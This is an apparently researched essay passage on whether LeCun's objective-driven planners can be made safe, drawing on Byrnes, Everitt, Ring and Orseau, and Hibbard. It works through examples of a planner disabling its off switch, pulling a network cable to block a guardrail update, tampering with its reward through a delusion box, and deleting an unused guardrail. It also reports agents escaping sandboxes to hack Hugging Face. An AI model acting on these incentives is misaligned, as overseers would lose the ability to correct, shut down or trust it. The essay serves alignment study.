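| Errors are independent and permanent, but the model makes 500 attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one | 96% |

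(The second and third rows ignore the extra tokens that corrections take up.)

Errors in different tokens are probably not independent, because they can have a common cause. A model that misinterprets a question may get 50 later tokens wrong as a result, but it may make no errors when it interprets the question correctly.

The assumption that errors are permanent fits the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 even less well. Before answering, these models write out working, often thousands of tokens long, in which they check intermediate results, correct mistakes and abandon approaches that fail. A model can still reach the right answer after a wrong step if it can go back and correct it. If e were fixed at 0.01, 5,000 tokens of working would leave less than one chance in a billion billion of a correct answer, yet these models often solve hard problems after working of that length. Either their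 error rate per token is far below 1%, or they recover from most of their errors. The corrections visible in their working show that recovery is at least part of the explanation.

Some systems also generate many candidate answers and select one, as in the last row of the table. That row assumes a perfect checker, which exists for few tasks. LeCun told Manyika that a system can run a program or check a proof, but more often a person has to judge the result. He described systems that generate and select as "no longer pure LLMs", which would put them outside his argument. That reply doesn't cover a model that writes out a single solution and corrects it along the way, because it still produces one token after another. If the training that teaches it to do so counts as a major redesign, the redesign has already happened and the formula barely applies to current models.

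The formula is more worrying when applied to actions, because a model can correct a sentence in its working but can't unsend an email. If an agent takes 500 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of irreversible harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 99.3%. The same calculation applies to a planner. If the arm has an independent 1% chance of touching someone each time it carries a cup, the chance that it touches someone at least once while carrying 500 cups is also 99.3%, whatever produces the movements.

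LeCun's argument about the long tail of prompts doesn't depend on the formula, so the formula's failure doesn't refute it. A model that is good at correcting its mathematical errors can still behave badly in situations its safety training didn't cover.

### Bengio's opposite recommendation

Bengio also considers language models unsafe, but he recommends a system with no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues call this system Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system would describe the world without trying to change it. The paper also suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of actions proposed by AI agents.

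Bengio defended the approach at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces a reply that it attributes to LeCun, and the wording is close to what he said in the 2025 interview. In it, LeCun says that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He argues that language models are unsafe "precisely because they don't have any objectives" and merely emulate the people whose text they learned from. He recommends doing "the exact opposite" of what Bengio proposes, by giving systems goals and building them so that they must fulfil those goals and respect the guardrails.

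Part of the disagreement arises because "objective" can mean either a training goal or a preference about the state of the world. A weather model is trained to predict accurately, and it is useful without preferring sunshine to rain. Bengio wants to avoid objectives of the second kind, so the fact that predictors also minimise an error during training does not rebut his argument.

Both proposals also include a predictor that has no goals of its own. LeCun's world model only predicts what would follow from an action, and it becomes part of an agent when engineers add an objective and a search procedure. This is a difficulty for Bengio's proposal too, because a user could write a script that asks the predictor which commands would most probably put the cup on the saucer and sends the answer straight to the arm. Together, the predictor and the script would do a planner's job, with no guardrail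 unless someone had added one.

Bengio is right only if training for accurate prediction doesn't produce hidden goals and people don't turn the predictor into an unguarded agent, which they would have a strong commercial reason to do. LeCun's recommendation depends on guardrails good enough to make a system with goals safe to run.

### Imitation as a source of safety

Some alignment researchers accept LeCun's description of language models and planners but conclude that language models are safer. Language models get most of their behaviour by imitating human text. LeCun regards this as the source of the danger, because people lie, insult and manipulate. But people also follow many unwritten rules, and a model that imitates them picks up many of those rules too. A planner starts with none of these rules, so nothing makes it avoid a harm that its objective leaves out.

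In the coffee example, the policy trained on human demonstrations would probably steer around the forearm without a rule about forearms. The planner needed a guardrail to do so, and that guardrail does not cover a laptop or a sleeping cat.

The critics argue that better search makes this problem worse. People want planners because they can find solutions that no person has demonstrated, but the same ability lets them find harmful solutions that their designers never thought to forbid. An imitator is less inventive, so it is less likely to find such harmful solutions. The critics think a suitable cost function may exist, perhaps one that works like human compassion, but that nobody yet knows how to write it. LeCun has a similar goal, hardwired empathy, but the critics are much less confident than he is that engineers are close to achieving it.

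The reversal is weaker for the language models of 2026 than for earlier ones, because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a program runs or a proof is correct. This training favours whatever earns the reward, including methods that no person would use. The critics grant that it pushes language models towards the behaviour critics fear, but they consider imitation the larger influence. If reinforcement learning becomes the larger influence, language models will lose much of the advantage this argument gives them.

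LeCun is right that these systems would be safer than language models if engineers can write guardrails that cover the serious hazards, if perception and the world model recognise those hazards before they happen, and if a powerful search can't find harmful plans that still score well. Fine-tuning must also remain less reliable than these safeguards. The critics are right if human habits remain a strong influence on language models, and if gaps in a hand-written cost function are more dangerous than gaps in safety training. Both sides could be wrong about the system they prefer, since a badly specified planner and a language model trained hard for reward could both be unsafe.

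### The rogue agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents. LeCun blamed poor human oversight and poor system design, and called the incidents "totally preventable". The agents were supposed to be confined to isolated computing environments called sandboxes, which LeCun described as "leaky and horribly designed". He also said many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher made a similar criticism the same week.

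These claims are about containment and would apply to any kind of agent, because whether a planner or a language model can get out depends on how secure its sandbox is. The incidents therefore don't support LeCun's architecture over language models. They are relevant to his plan for developing it, because he proposes in his Harvard slides to solve the alignment problem through trial and error in sandboxed systems. If a leading laboratory can build a sandbox that an agent can escape, that plan needs better sandboxes than the industry has been using.

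Another of his remarks does address the agents' goals: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." This seems to conflict with his view that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives. If the agents did pursue the task they were given, the problem was that the task didn't rule out attacking a real company, and an objective-driven system can have the same problem.

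Suppose a planner's task cost fell as it did better in a hacking exercise. If its world model predicted that breaking into a real company would lower that cost, the task cost would favour breaking in. A guardrail against entering outside systems might stop it, provided that the cost function could detect an intrusion in the predicted states. No one has tested the robot planners based on LeCun's proposal in this way.

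LeCun may not intend these systems to do the same work as language models, at least for now. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, quotes him describing AMI's work as AI for the physical world, which "is not about language". An industrial controller would do a different job from the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a good safety record in a refinery would not establish whether the same design would be safer than a language model at writing code with internet access.

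## Can anyone write a cost that keeps such a system safe?

LeCun's safety case depends on guardrail terms that he has described but not written. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, argues that nobody yet knows how to write them. His critique, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), focuses on the intrinsic cost, the fixed part of the cost in LeCun's 2022 design. Byrnes accepts that an architecture like LeCun's might lead to kind and controllable AI, but someone would first have to work out what code to put in the intrinsic cost. He expects the terms that LeCun's paper suggests to produce a system that works against human control.

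### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes argues that hunger, pain and curiosity, three of the drives in LeCun's paper, each give a capable planner a reason to take control away from people.

A designer could implement hunger as a cost term that rises as the battery runs down. If the world model predicts that people might not recharge the robot, plans that secure the power supply score better than plans that rely on people. The robot might sweet-talk its owners into recharging it, or get itself into a position where it can recharge without asking. A pain term has a similar effect, because people can damage a robot or fail to protect it. With a curiosity term, people might run out of new things to show the robot, so plans that let it explore without permission score better.

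None of these terms refers to power, but instrumental convergence, the problem in Russell's coffee example, gives a system a reason to seek power and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Byrnes expects this problem with useful goals too, such as designing a better solar cell.

Byrnes argues that many people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity are pleasant colleagues because they also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath has the first three drives too, but treating him kindly doesn't make him kind. He may cooperate as long as it benefits him. The safety of the design therefore depends on the social terms in its cost, or on guardrails that serve the same purpose.

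### The off switch as a planning problem

The incentive to disable an off switch can be strong even without animal-like drives. Suppose the coffee arm has a long row of cups to deliver, one per step, and each delivery has a cost of −1, which is equivalent to earning one point. After each step there is a 2% chance that someone switches the arm off for good. The arm can leave the switch alone and keep delivering, or it can spend its first five steps disabling the switch, while the 2% risk still applies, and then deliver cups without interruption.

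If the planner looks H steps ahead, the expected number of cups is

leave the switch alone: 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^(H−1) = 50 × (1 − 0.98^H)

disable it first: 0.98^5 × (H − 5), for H of at least 5

| Steps planned ahead | Leave the switch alone | Disable it first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 30 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| 31 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 85.9 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 899.4 |

With a horizon of five steps, disabling the switch takes all the available time, so the arm delivers nothing. With a horizon of 100 steps, disabling it almost doubles the expected deliveries. Disabling the switch becomes the better plan at 31 steps, although the cost function, the switch and the arm stay the same. A test at a short horizon would therefore not show what the planner does at a long one.

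The result also depends on the world model, which must represent the switch and predict that pressing it ends the deliveries, that some sequence of arm movements would stop it from working, and that nobody will notice and pull out the plug. The model must also predict more than one future. At any given step, the most likely event is that nobody touches the switch, so a planner that considers only the most likely future predicts 100 cups if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it disables it. Most robot planners built so far predict a single future, which protects people here only because the prediction is poor.

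The planner also has more reason to disable the switch when people use it more often. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.1% per step instead of 2%, leaving the switch alone yields 95.2 cups over 100 steps and disabling it yields 94.5, so the planner has no reason to interfere.

A short horizon also protects less than it appears to from the table, because the critic in LeCun's design forecasts the cost beyond the end of the plan. If the planner looks five steps ahead out of 100, a good critic would forecast 95 more cups from a state with a disabled switch and about 43 from one with a working switch. Adding this forecast to the five-step plan gives the same totals as planning all 100 steps. The critic would need to have learned about disabled switches, from experience or from the world model's predictions.

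### Wrong weights and missing terms

An engineer could add a guardrail cost of 50 for disabling the switch. That is enough at 100 steps, where disabling it gains 42.5 cups. At 1,000 steps, disabling it gains about 849 cups, so the planner would accept the penalty: the guardrail covers the right hazard, but its weight is too low.

The forearm guardrail has the same weakness. With the original penalty and margin, touching the person costs 200. Suppose shelves block the detour and the forearm lies right across the path. With the cup 90 centimetres from the saucer, going straight through costs 290, made up of 90 for the task and 200 for the contact. Leaving the cup where it is costs 270, so the arm stays still. If the distances double, so that the cup starts 180 centimetres away and the arm covers 60 in each step, going through costs 180 plus 200, or 380, while staying costs 540, so the arm hits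 the person.

Leaving a term out of the cost is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. Suppose two detours have total costs of 99 and 100, and the lower-cost one carries the coffee over an open laptop. If the cost has no term for laptops, the planner takes that route to save one point, and would do so to save a hundredth of a point. Even if the world model predicts the spill perfectly, the prediction doesn't affect the choice, because nothing in the cost depends on it.

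This indifference becomes more harmful when the omitted thing competes with something the cost counts. If a robot must divide an hour between delivering cups and wiping up spills, and the cost counts only deliveries, the best plan includes no wiping, and a better planner gets closer to that plan.

Wrong weights are easier to find. The log of the collision would show that the planner accepted a guardrail cost of 200, whereas the log of the laptop accident would show only a low total, as if everything had gone well.

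Some researchers have tried to make systems allow for missing terms. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on inverse reward design, a method that treats the objective a designer wrote as evidence about the one they wanted. If the engineer wrote the coffee cost for tables without laptops, the lack of a laptop term doesn't show that laptops don't matter. A cautious planner could then avoid laptops or ask about them. The paper reports that earlier work had avoided some negative side effects this way. The method still has to represent laptops as something the engineer might care about, and a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't mention will often be unable to move.

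### A general term for empathy

Since nobody can list every hazard, a designer might prefer one broad cost term for human welfare. In his paper, LeCun suggests several social drives, such as a low cost "when perceiving joy in nearby humans", but describes each in only a phrase. Byrnes therefore had to guess at an implementation, and he says LeCun may have had something else in mind.

In his reconstruction, engineers first record video from the robot as it moves around. They pay people to score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans feeling joy, is the robot in human company, is a human praising it, and is a human in pain? They combine the five scores into one, with pain counting negatively, and train a network to predict the combined score for any frame. Finally, they freeze the network's weights, because LeCun requires the intrinsic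 cost to be immutable, and add the network to that cost.

Byrnes then imagines a ward in which the AI has strapped people to beds and put them on drips of morphine and heroin. In their delirium, they repeatedly thank the AI for keeping the drip on. The ward scores 10 each for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 1 for pain. If the network adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth, the total is 39, the highest possible. An ordinary afternoon in an office might score 6, 5, 8 and 2, with 2 for pain, for a total of 19.

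In the discussion below his post, Byrnes calls this ward one of a near-infinite number of odd cases in which the network would give results that nobody wants. He does not predict that such a system would build it. Whether the AI pursued any of these cases would depend on how the frozen network scores scenes unlike those that people labelled, and on how the critic forecasts the cost of plans unlike any the system has tried. A strong planner makes both the scores and the forecasts less reliable, because its search favours plans with mistakenly low costs.

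One commenter proposed a better objective, based on how people today would judge the plan if they were fully informed and nobody coerced or manipulated them. Most people would reject the ward, so it would score badly on this objective. Byrnes agreed that improving on LeCun's sketch is easy. But he wants a cost that gives strong reason to believe the resulting AI will be safe, and he says that neither he nor anyone else has one. The commenter also recognised that even if an AI understood what informed people would think of a plan, we might not know how to make its cost depend on that understanding.

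### Removing the harmful drives

If drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity cause trouble, designers could leave them out. In his later talks, LeCun partly does this by having the user supply the goal. Byrnes objects that an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and that other goals have the same side effects. The off-switch example supports his second point, since the arm in it has no drives and its only goal is to deliver cups.

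Removing standing drives still helps, because an arm with no task gains nothing by disabling the switch. Limiting the task helps further. Suppose only the first ten cups count. Over 100 steps, leaving the switch alone then yields 9.1 counted cups and disabling it yields 9.0, so the planner leaves it alone. But this result depends on how long disabling takes. If it takes one step instead of five, it yields 9.8 counted cups, and the planner disables the switch.

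A commenter on a later post by Byrnes, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), proposed a related remedy, training AI systems to be averse to risk. Such a system would prefer a small, certain payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes answered with the case of an AI that people ask for help against a dangerous rival system. People may ignore its honest advice, so if escaping is more likely to work, a cautious AI has reason to escape. Risk aversion, like the ten-cup limit, therefore protects people only when cooperation is the safer option for the machine. Byrnes also argues in the post that a ruthless AI with an aversion to being caught would wait until it had a very good plan.

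### Guardrails as laws, improved by trial

LeCun compares guardrails to laws, which suggests that designers do not have to get guardrails right the first time. *Alignment is social*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the comparison some support. It describes the fundamental alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others, and argues that AI researchers have paid too little attention to how societies deal with this problem.

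But laws depend on police and courts that can usually overpower an offender, and on most people behaving decently in many situations that no law covers. A planner has no decency to make up for gaps in its guardrails. In his 2026 post, Byrnes also considers whether people are honest and helpful partly because they might otherwise get caught, a risk that a vastly more capable AI might reduce to almost nothing. He argues both sides and concludes that some such motives could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up in a particular way.

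Engineers can fix a guardrail after it fails, for example by adding a term for laptops after the first one is ruined. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* notes that experts already design most reward functions for reinforcement learning by trial and error. The real measure of success, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, is often too sparse to learn from, so they try denser substitutes until one both improves the result and speeds up learning. The paper warns of overfitting, where a substitute works well in the conditions in which its designers tuned it and badly elsewhere.

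Trial and error is also less useful against an AI that disables its off switch, because the failure removes the means of correcting it. Engineers will learn a lot about collisions and spills from the rat-like and cat-like machines that LeCun expects first. But they won't learn whether a guardrail stops a planner from disabling its off switch until they have a planner that could find a way to disable it.

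Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out the cost before they develop and publish the rest of the architecture. Otherwise, the world could have a recipe for powerful and callous AI before it has one for powerful and friendly AI. He compares leaving the cost until last to engineering a new intelligent species and only later asking whether it will care about people. He grants that a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but he does not consider that argument airtight. Kindness may, for instance, develop only in someone who grows up in a human body among other people.

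### Reading the cost from the world model's concepts

Another commenter on Byrnes's critique pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the world model's latent state rather than raw video. A good world model might distinguish a happy person from a drugged one, and a cost that used this distinction could be high for the ward.

Byrnes agreed that this might make the empathy network's guesses about new scenes more reliable, but he thought it would make labelling harder, because people can't judge a latent state by looking at it, as they can a video frame. A latent state may also reflect which aspect of a scene the system is representing, as well as what is in front of the camera. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right label depends on which of these the latent state represents.

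The meaning of the latent state can also change. If the world model keeps learning, the numbers that once represented distress may come to represent something else, while the cost function applied to them stays fixed. Freezing the encoder, as the V-JEPA 2-AC team did, prevents this drift but also stops it from learning to represent anything new.

In his 2026 post, Byrnes presents this as a dilemma about the labels. If engineers keep adding labels, the AI will eventually reach situations where they no longer match what the engineers meant, and its planning will exploit the difference. If engineers stop, the old labels lose their meaning as the AI's concepts change. He finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continued labelling.

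### Leventov's altruism controller

Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of Byrnes's critique, thinks a modified version of LeCun's design might work. His main addition is an "altruism controller", a module that records how much of a plan's cost comes from social terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. The normal balance between them depends on the level of planning. A robot opening a cabinet to look for a knife can reasonably move its arm in the way that saves the most energy, but when it plans a whole day, the welfare of the people around it should matter more than a full battery.

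If instrumental terms have an unusually large influence on a plan, or the situation is entirely new, the controller interrupts and either triggers planning at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor to propose more social plans. Leventov also suggests separate networks that translate latent states into readable text. To keep those networks and people's understanding up to date, he would let the high-level parts of the world model change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years.

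The controller could catch a robot whose plans for the day were mostly about securing its battery. It wouldn't catch the ward case, because the low cost there comes almost entirely from the social terms. The controller checks which terms determine a plan, but it can't check whether those terms measure the right thing.

Leventov also proposes adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and reasoning, though he recognises that people disagree about these standards. Byrnes replies that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted, so he doesn't think the disagreement is the main obstacle. Leventov accepts that his design offers no guarantee, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. He says the same is true of most other approaches to alignment, and that his own would depend on an enormous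 amount of new science.

### Byrnes's search for a social reward

Byrnes has since tried to answer his own question, mostly in work on reinforcement learning. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost cursory and flawed, but credits him for proposing something, which most researchers in the area do not do.

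To show why the problem is hard, he compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, because a reward function that responds to observed behaviour can penalise only the lies it detects. A guardrail against spills has this problem if it reads a state based on the camera image, since hiding the puddle behind a box may lower the cost as much as wiping it up.

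One way around this is to judge the plan itself. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, describes an AI that scores each plan for how well it matches two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks one that does well on both. The second idea applies throughout the plan, because otherwise the AI could take over and hand power back at the end. This fits well with LeCun's guardrails, which also apply to every step, but someone still has to turn "in control" into code.

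In a comment on that post, Byrnes observes that anyone who had completely written down the right motivation could put it straight into a planner and do without reinforcement learning. LeCun's design comes close to this, but it lacks a complete description of the right motivation. It removes the step in which a reward shapes a learned policy, although the critic still has to learn.

Byrnes looks for such a cost in the brain, which he divides into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture and predicts that some of the most useful ideas for alignment will come from it. Byrnes guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode. If he is right, the function is short enough for people to write once someone finds out what it contains.

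Byrnes's 2026 post concentrates on two human drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. He expects that a powerful AI with only this drive would again leave people strapped to tables on heroin drips. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you, or when you imagine they would. In people it develops into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a habit of following norms, and Byrnes hopes it would restrain the push to maximise pleasure.

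He is not confident about the combination. An AI that cares about approval might learn only to seem honest, which is probably easier than learning to be honest. He also does not know how strong each drive should be. His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that works out how to handle the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what it finds. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but considers the alternatives worse.

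Designers may not need to copy human motives this closely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour on the inputs it actually meets that give it an opportunity to go rogue. That is easier than writing a cost for compassion. The essay concedes that it does not resolve the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an AI with long-term goals finds a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid. For example, if a guardrail forbids the arm to touch its switch, the arm could stack trays in front of the switch so that nobody can reach it.

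### How capable does the system have to be?

Wrong weights and missing terms cause trouble in weak systems too. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks for common errors to reward functions published in leading venues for research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of the functions. According to the paper, the checks are also useful for cost functions. The researchers who designed these reward functions were working on one well-studied task in which the main hazards are obvious.

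In a well-known example, an AI playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* earned a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It needed no model of people and no long-term plan. Failures like this support Byrnes's claim that costs are hard to write, but they don't show that the errors would be catastrophic, because they are usually visible and engineers can correct them and try again.

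The off-switch argument applies only to a planner that can foresee a shutdown and find a way to prevent it. V-JEPA 2-AC looks one action ahead, so it lacks that foresight, and its cost is the distance to a goal image, which includes no reward for staying on. The hungry robot would need a detailed model of people to talk its owners into recharging it. To build the ward, a system would also need to be able to overpower people, or outwit them for long enough to finish building.

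Byrnes writes explicitly about AI that can invent technology and carry out long projects, and his more alarming conclusions apply only to such systems. LeCun's programme aims to add some of the missing abilities. Hierarchical planning would let a planner look further ahead, and sampling several possible futures would let it account for a 2% chance that someone presses the switch.

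## Does a fixed cost stop the system from tampering with it?

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the system's behaviour can't drift towards something harmful. "Immutable" could mean that training never changes the cost's weights, that the system can't physically alter the cost's code or inputs, or that the cost keeps its meaning while the rest of the system learns. Fixing the cost guarantees only the first of these.

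Engineers can easily keep the cost fixed during training by excluding its weights from the updates, as the V-JEPA 2-AC team did with its encoder. But the weights are still stored in a file on a computer, and the cost still depends on cameras and a world model for its input. If a planner can affect any of these, the plan with the lowest cost may be one that interferes with them.

### Two kinds of tampering

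*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that calculates the reward from tampering with the information that the function receives. If the coffee arm used the keyboard of its control computer to change the guardrail penalty from 10 to 0, it would be tampering with the function. If it held a photograph of the finished scene in front of its camera, it would leave the function intact but give it false information. The *CoastRunners* boat exploited a badly chosen score without tampering with either the function or the information it received.

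Some versions of the game *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable game-playing system could use this bug to set its own score. As an example of input tampering, Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) used a thought experiment called the *delusion box* to study input tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent, and can replace any observation with another. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. They considered which of four idealised agents would reprogram it.

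An agent that maximises an observed reward sets the box to report the highest possible reward, which is 1. If r is the average reward it expects without the box, it does this at the latest when the probability it assigns to the box's existence exceeds

1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.5, the threshold is 67%. An agent with a goal defined by its observations has the box produce those observations, and an agent that tries to predict its observations has the box produce predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because a box it programmed itself teaches it little about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but do not fully prove them.

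A deluded agent may still act. The reward-maximising agent needs to falsify only the reward and can still observe everything else. Once its reward is at the maximum, it can lose that reward only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### Judging the future by the present cost

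A planner can avoid one kind of tampering because it can run its cost function on imagined states. It can score a future with the function installed now, even if that function would no longer be installed when the future arrived. Let C_t be the cost function installed at step t. A system that minimises the costs it will actually register minimises

C_1(s_1) + C_2(s_2) + … + C_H(s_H)

and a system that judges by its present cost minimises

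C_0(s_1) + C_0(s_2) + … + C_0(s_H)

Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

Suppose the coffee arm can choose between the detour around the forearm and a new plan. In the new plan, it leaves the cup where it is and uses the keyboard to make the cost function return 0 for every state from the second step onward.

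| Plan | Distance to saucer after each step | Total of the costs it would register | Total by the present cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 63, 36, 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Rewrite the function | 90, 90, 90 | 90 + 0 + 0 = 90 | 270 |

An arm that minimises the costs it will register rewrites its cost function and never delivers the coffee. It takes the detour if it instead evaluates outcomes with its present cost function, which assigns a high cost to an undelivered cup regardless of the number the computer displays.

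Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, compares this to his own reasons for avoiding methamphetamine. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he writes that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and that he rejects it because he values them now. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proves that an agent of this kind will not rewrite its own utility function (utility, like reward, is cost with the sign reversed). The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can't read or write its program.

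LeCun's planner applies its intrinsic cost to predicted states, so it already has this defence within its horizon. The critic is more exposed because it learns from stored costs. Suppose the arm once hit the keyboard by accident and the cost function returned 0 for the next hour. The memory would hold an hour of states recorded at zero cost, and the critic could learn to predict a low cost whenever the hand is near the keyboard. The planner would then favour plans that return the hand to the keyboard. Engineers could prevent this by recalculating the stored costs with a clean copy of the function before they train the critic.

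### Scoring the cup instead of its picture

V-JEPA 2-AC's current cost would not stop the robot from holding a photograph of the goal up to its camera. The cost compares the predicted encoding of the next camera image with that of a goal picture, so if the system accurately predicted the result of holding up the photograph, it would give that action a low cost before the arm moved.

Hibbard's answer is to calculate the score from what the world model infers, such as the cup, instead of from the observations. In one of his two examples, the agent observes a variable that takes a new random value every four steps, like a coin being tossed. The agent earns a point each time it correctly predicts the coin's next position. It also has a delusion box that can overwrite its view of the coin.

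Hibbard's score compares each guess with the coin in the agent's model. If it used the agent's observation instead, the box could make every guess correct. With a clear view, the agent is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, which averages 0.875 points per step. With the box on, it can only guess, and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

Hibbard notes that two examples don't prove the general case. The incentive also depends on uncertainty, since an agent that had learned a perfectly regular pattern would lose nothing by blinding itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a counterexample in which a utility function depends on the state of the world but still favours delusion, because the part of the state it measures is the falsified signal. Hibbard replied that his functions are different in spirit.

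The arm's latent state therefore has to represent the cup separately from the camera's view of it. Everitt and colleagues argue that training for prediction encourages this when later observations can reveal the truth. If the photograph may fall down in a minute, a model that predicts images a minute ahead has to keep track of the real cup, while a model that predicts only the next image has much less need to. The cost function must also score the latent state correctly. Otherwise the planner can search for states that the function scores wrongly.

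This analysis also bears on where engineers put the sensors. When the planner and the cost share a camera, covering it deprives the planner of information it needs, so tampering makes the task harder. Engineers might give the guardrail its own camera so that one fault can't disable both, but the arm could then cover that camera and still see clearly through the other.

### A reason to resist correction

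A planner that protects its present cost from vandalism may also stop its engineers from correcting it. Suppose an engineer forgot the forearm guardrail, so the cost includes only distance. The arm has ten cups to deliver, and the cost of each delivery is 90 by the straight path or 99 by the detour. After the first cup, the engineer will use the network to install the guardrail, after which the arm will take the detour. The arm could prevent this by first pulling out the network cable, which adds 20 to the total cost.

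If the planner anticipates how it will behave after the update, its totals by the present cost are:

leave the cable in: 90 + 9 × 99 = 981

pull the cable out: 20 + 10 × 90 = 920

So the system pulls out the cable, because the guardrail makes the next nine deliveries worse, judged by the system's present cost function. It gains nothing from a false score and doesn't object to engineers as such. This is a case of instrumental convergence in which the system has reason to preserve the cost function itself.

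Everitt and colleagues describe a way to remove this incentive. The planner can choose each action as if its present cost would also govern all its later actions, even when it won't. It then predicts a total cost of 900 if it leaves the cable in and 920 if it pulls it out, so it leaves it in. The update arrives, and the arm takes the detour for the other nine cups.

They illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects the reward if the agent passes. The agent can also change the reward by stepping on certain tiles.

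| How the agent evaluates its plans | What the best plan does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will register | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects both |
| By its present reward, anticipating its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its present reward, as if that reward will always govern it | Leaves the settings alone, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
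| By the reward the user intends, with the user's input as evidence | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues derived these results for ideal agents and did not measure them in trained ones. An agent that ignores future changes to its cost also has no incentive to protect it against accidents or hackers, so designers have to choose between a cost that the system defends and one that people can easily correct. An agent that treats people's input as evidence can plan for corrections and accept them, but its cost is no longer fixed. If its assumptions about people are wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative or extract information from people by force.

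Ordinary model-predictive control is close to the version that accepts correction, because it optimises a whole sequence of actions under one cost function. Learned components can reintroduce the incentive to resist correction. In a hierarchical system, the upper world model learns what happens when the lower planner pursues a subgoal, so it could learn that deliveries take longer after a guardrail update. A critic trained on what the system actually did could learn the same thing.

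The defence also assumes that nobody else responds to the cost function. If engineers inspected the guardrail settings and let well-guarded arms work faster, an arm could gain by changing its settings to look well guarded. The defence covers only changes to the cost function, so an arm whose world model predicts that a shutdown stops its deliveries still has a reason to disable the switch.

Engineers could instead protect the cost function with isolated hardware or encryption. Everitt and colleagues expect this to have limited success, because a sufficiently capable system may find a way around most defences. They would prefer a system that has no incentive to tamper with the cost function.

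### Guardrails that have never produced a cost

Byrnes has pointed out that a system could remove a guardrail even when it judges the future by its current values. In many designs, a learned critic determines the system's preferences among long-term plans. A cost term that has always returned zero has had no effect on the critic, so the critic predicts no loss from deleting it. A capable system might therefore delete the term permanently and later enter a situation in which the term would have mattered.

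Suppose the arm has worked for a year without anyone coming near it, so the forearm guardrail has never added to the cost. Deleting the guardrail would free the computing time its forearm detector uses and make each delivery slightly faster. If the planner looks five steps ahead and nobody is in the room, the present cost of those steps is the same with or without the guardrail. For later steps, the critic predicts faster deliveries and no collisions if the guardrail is deleted.

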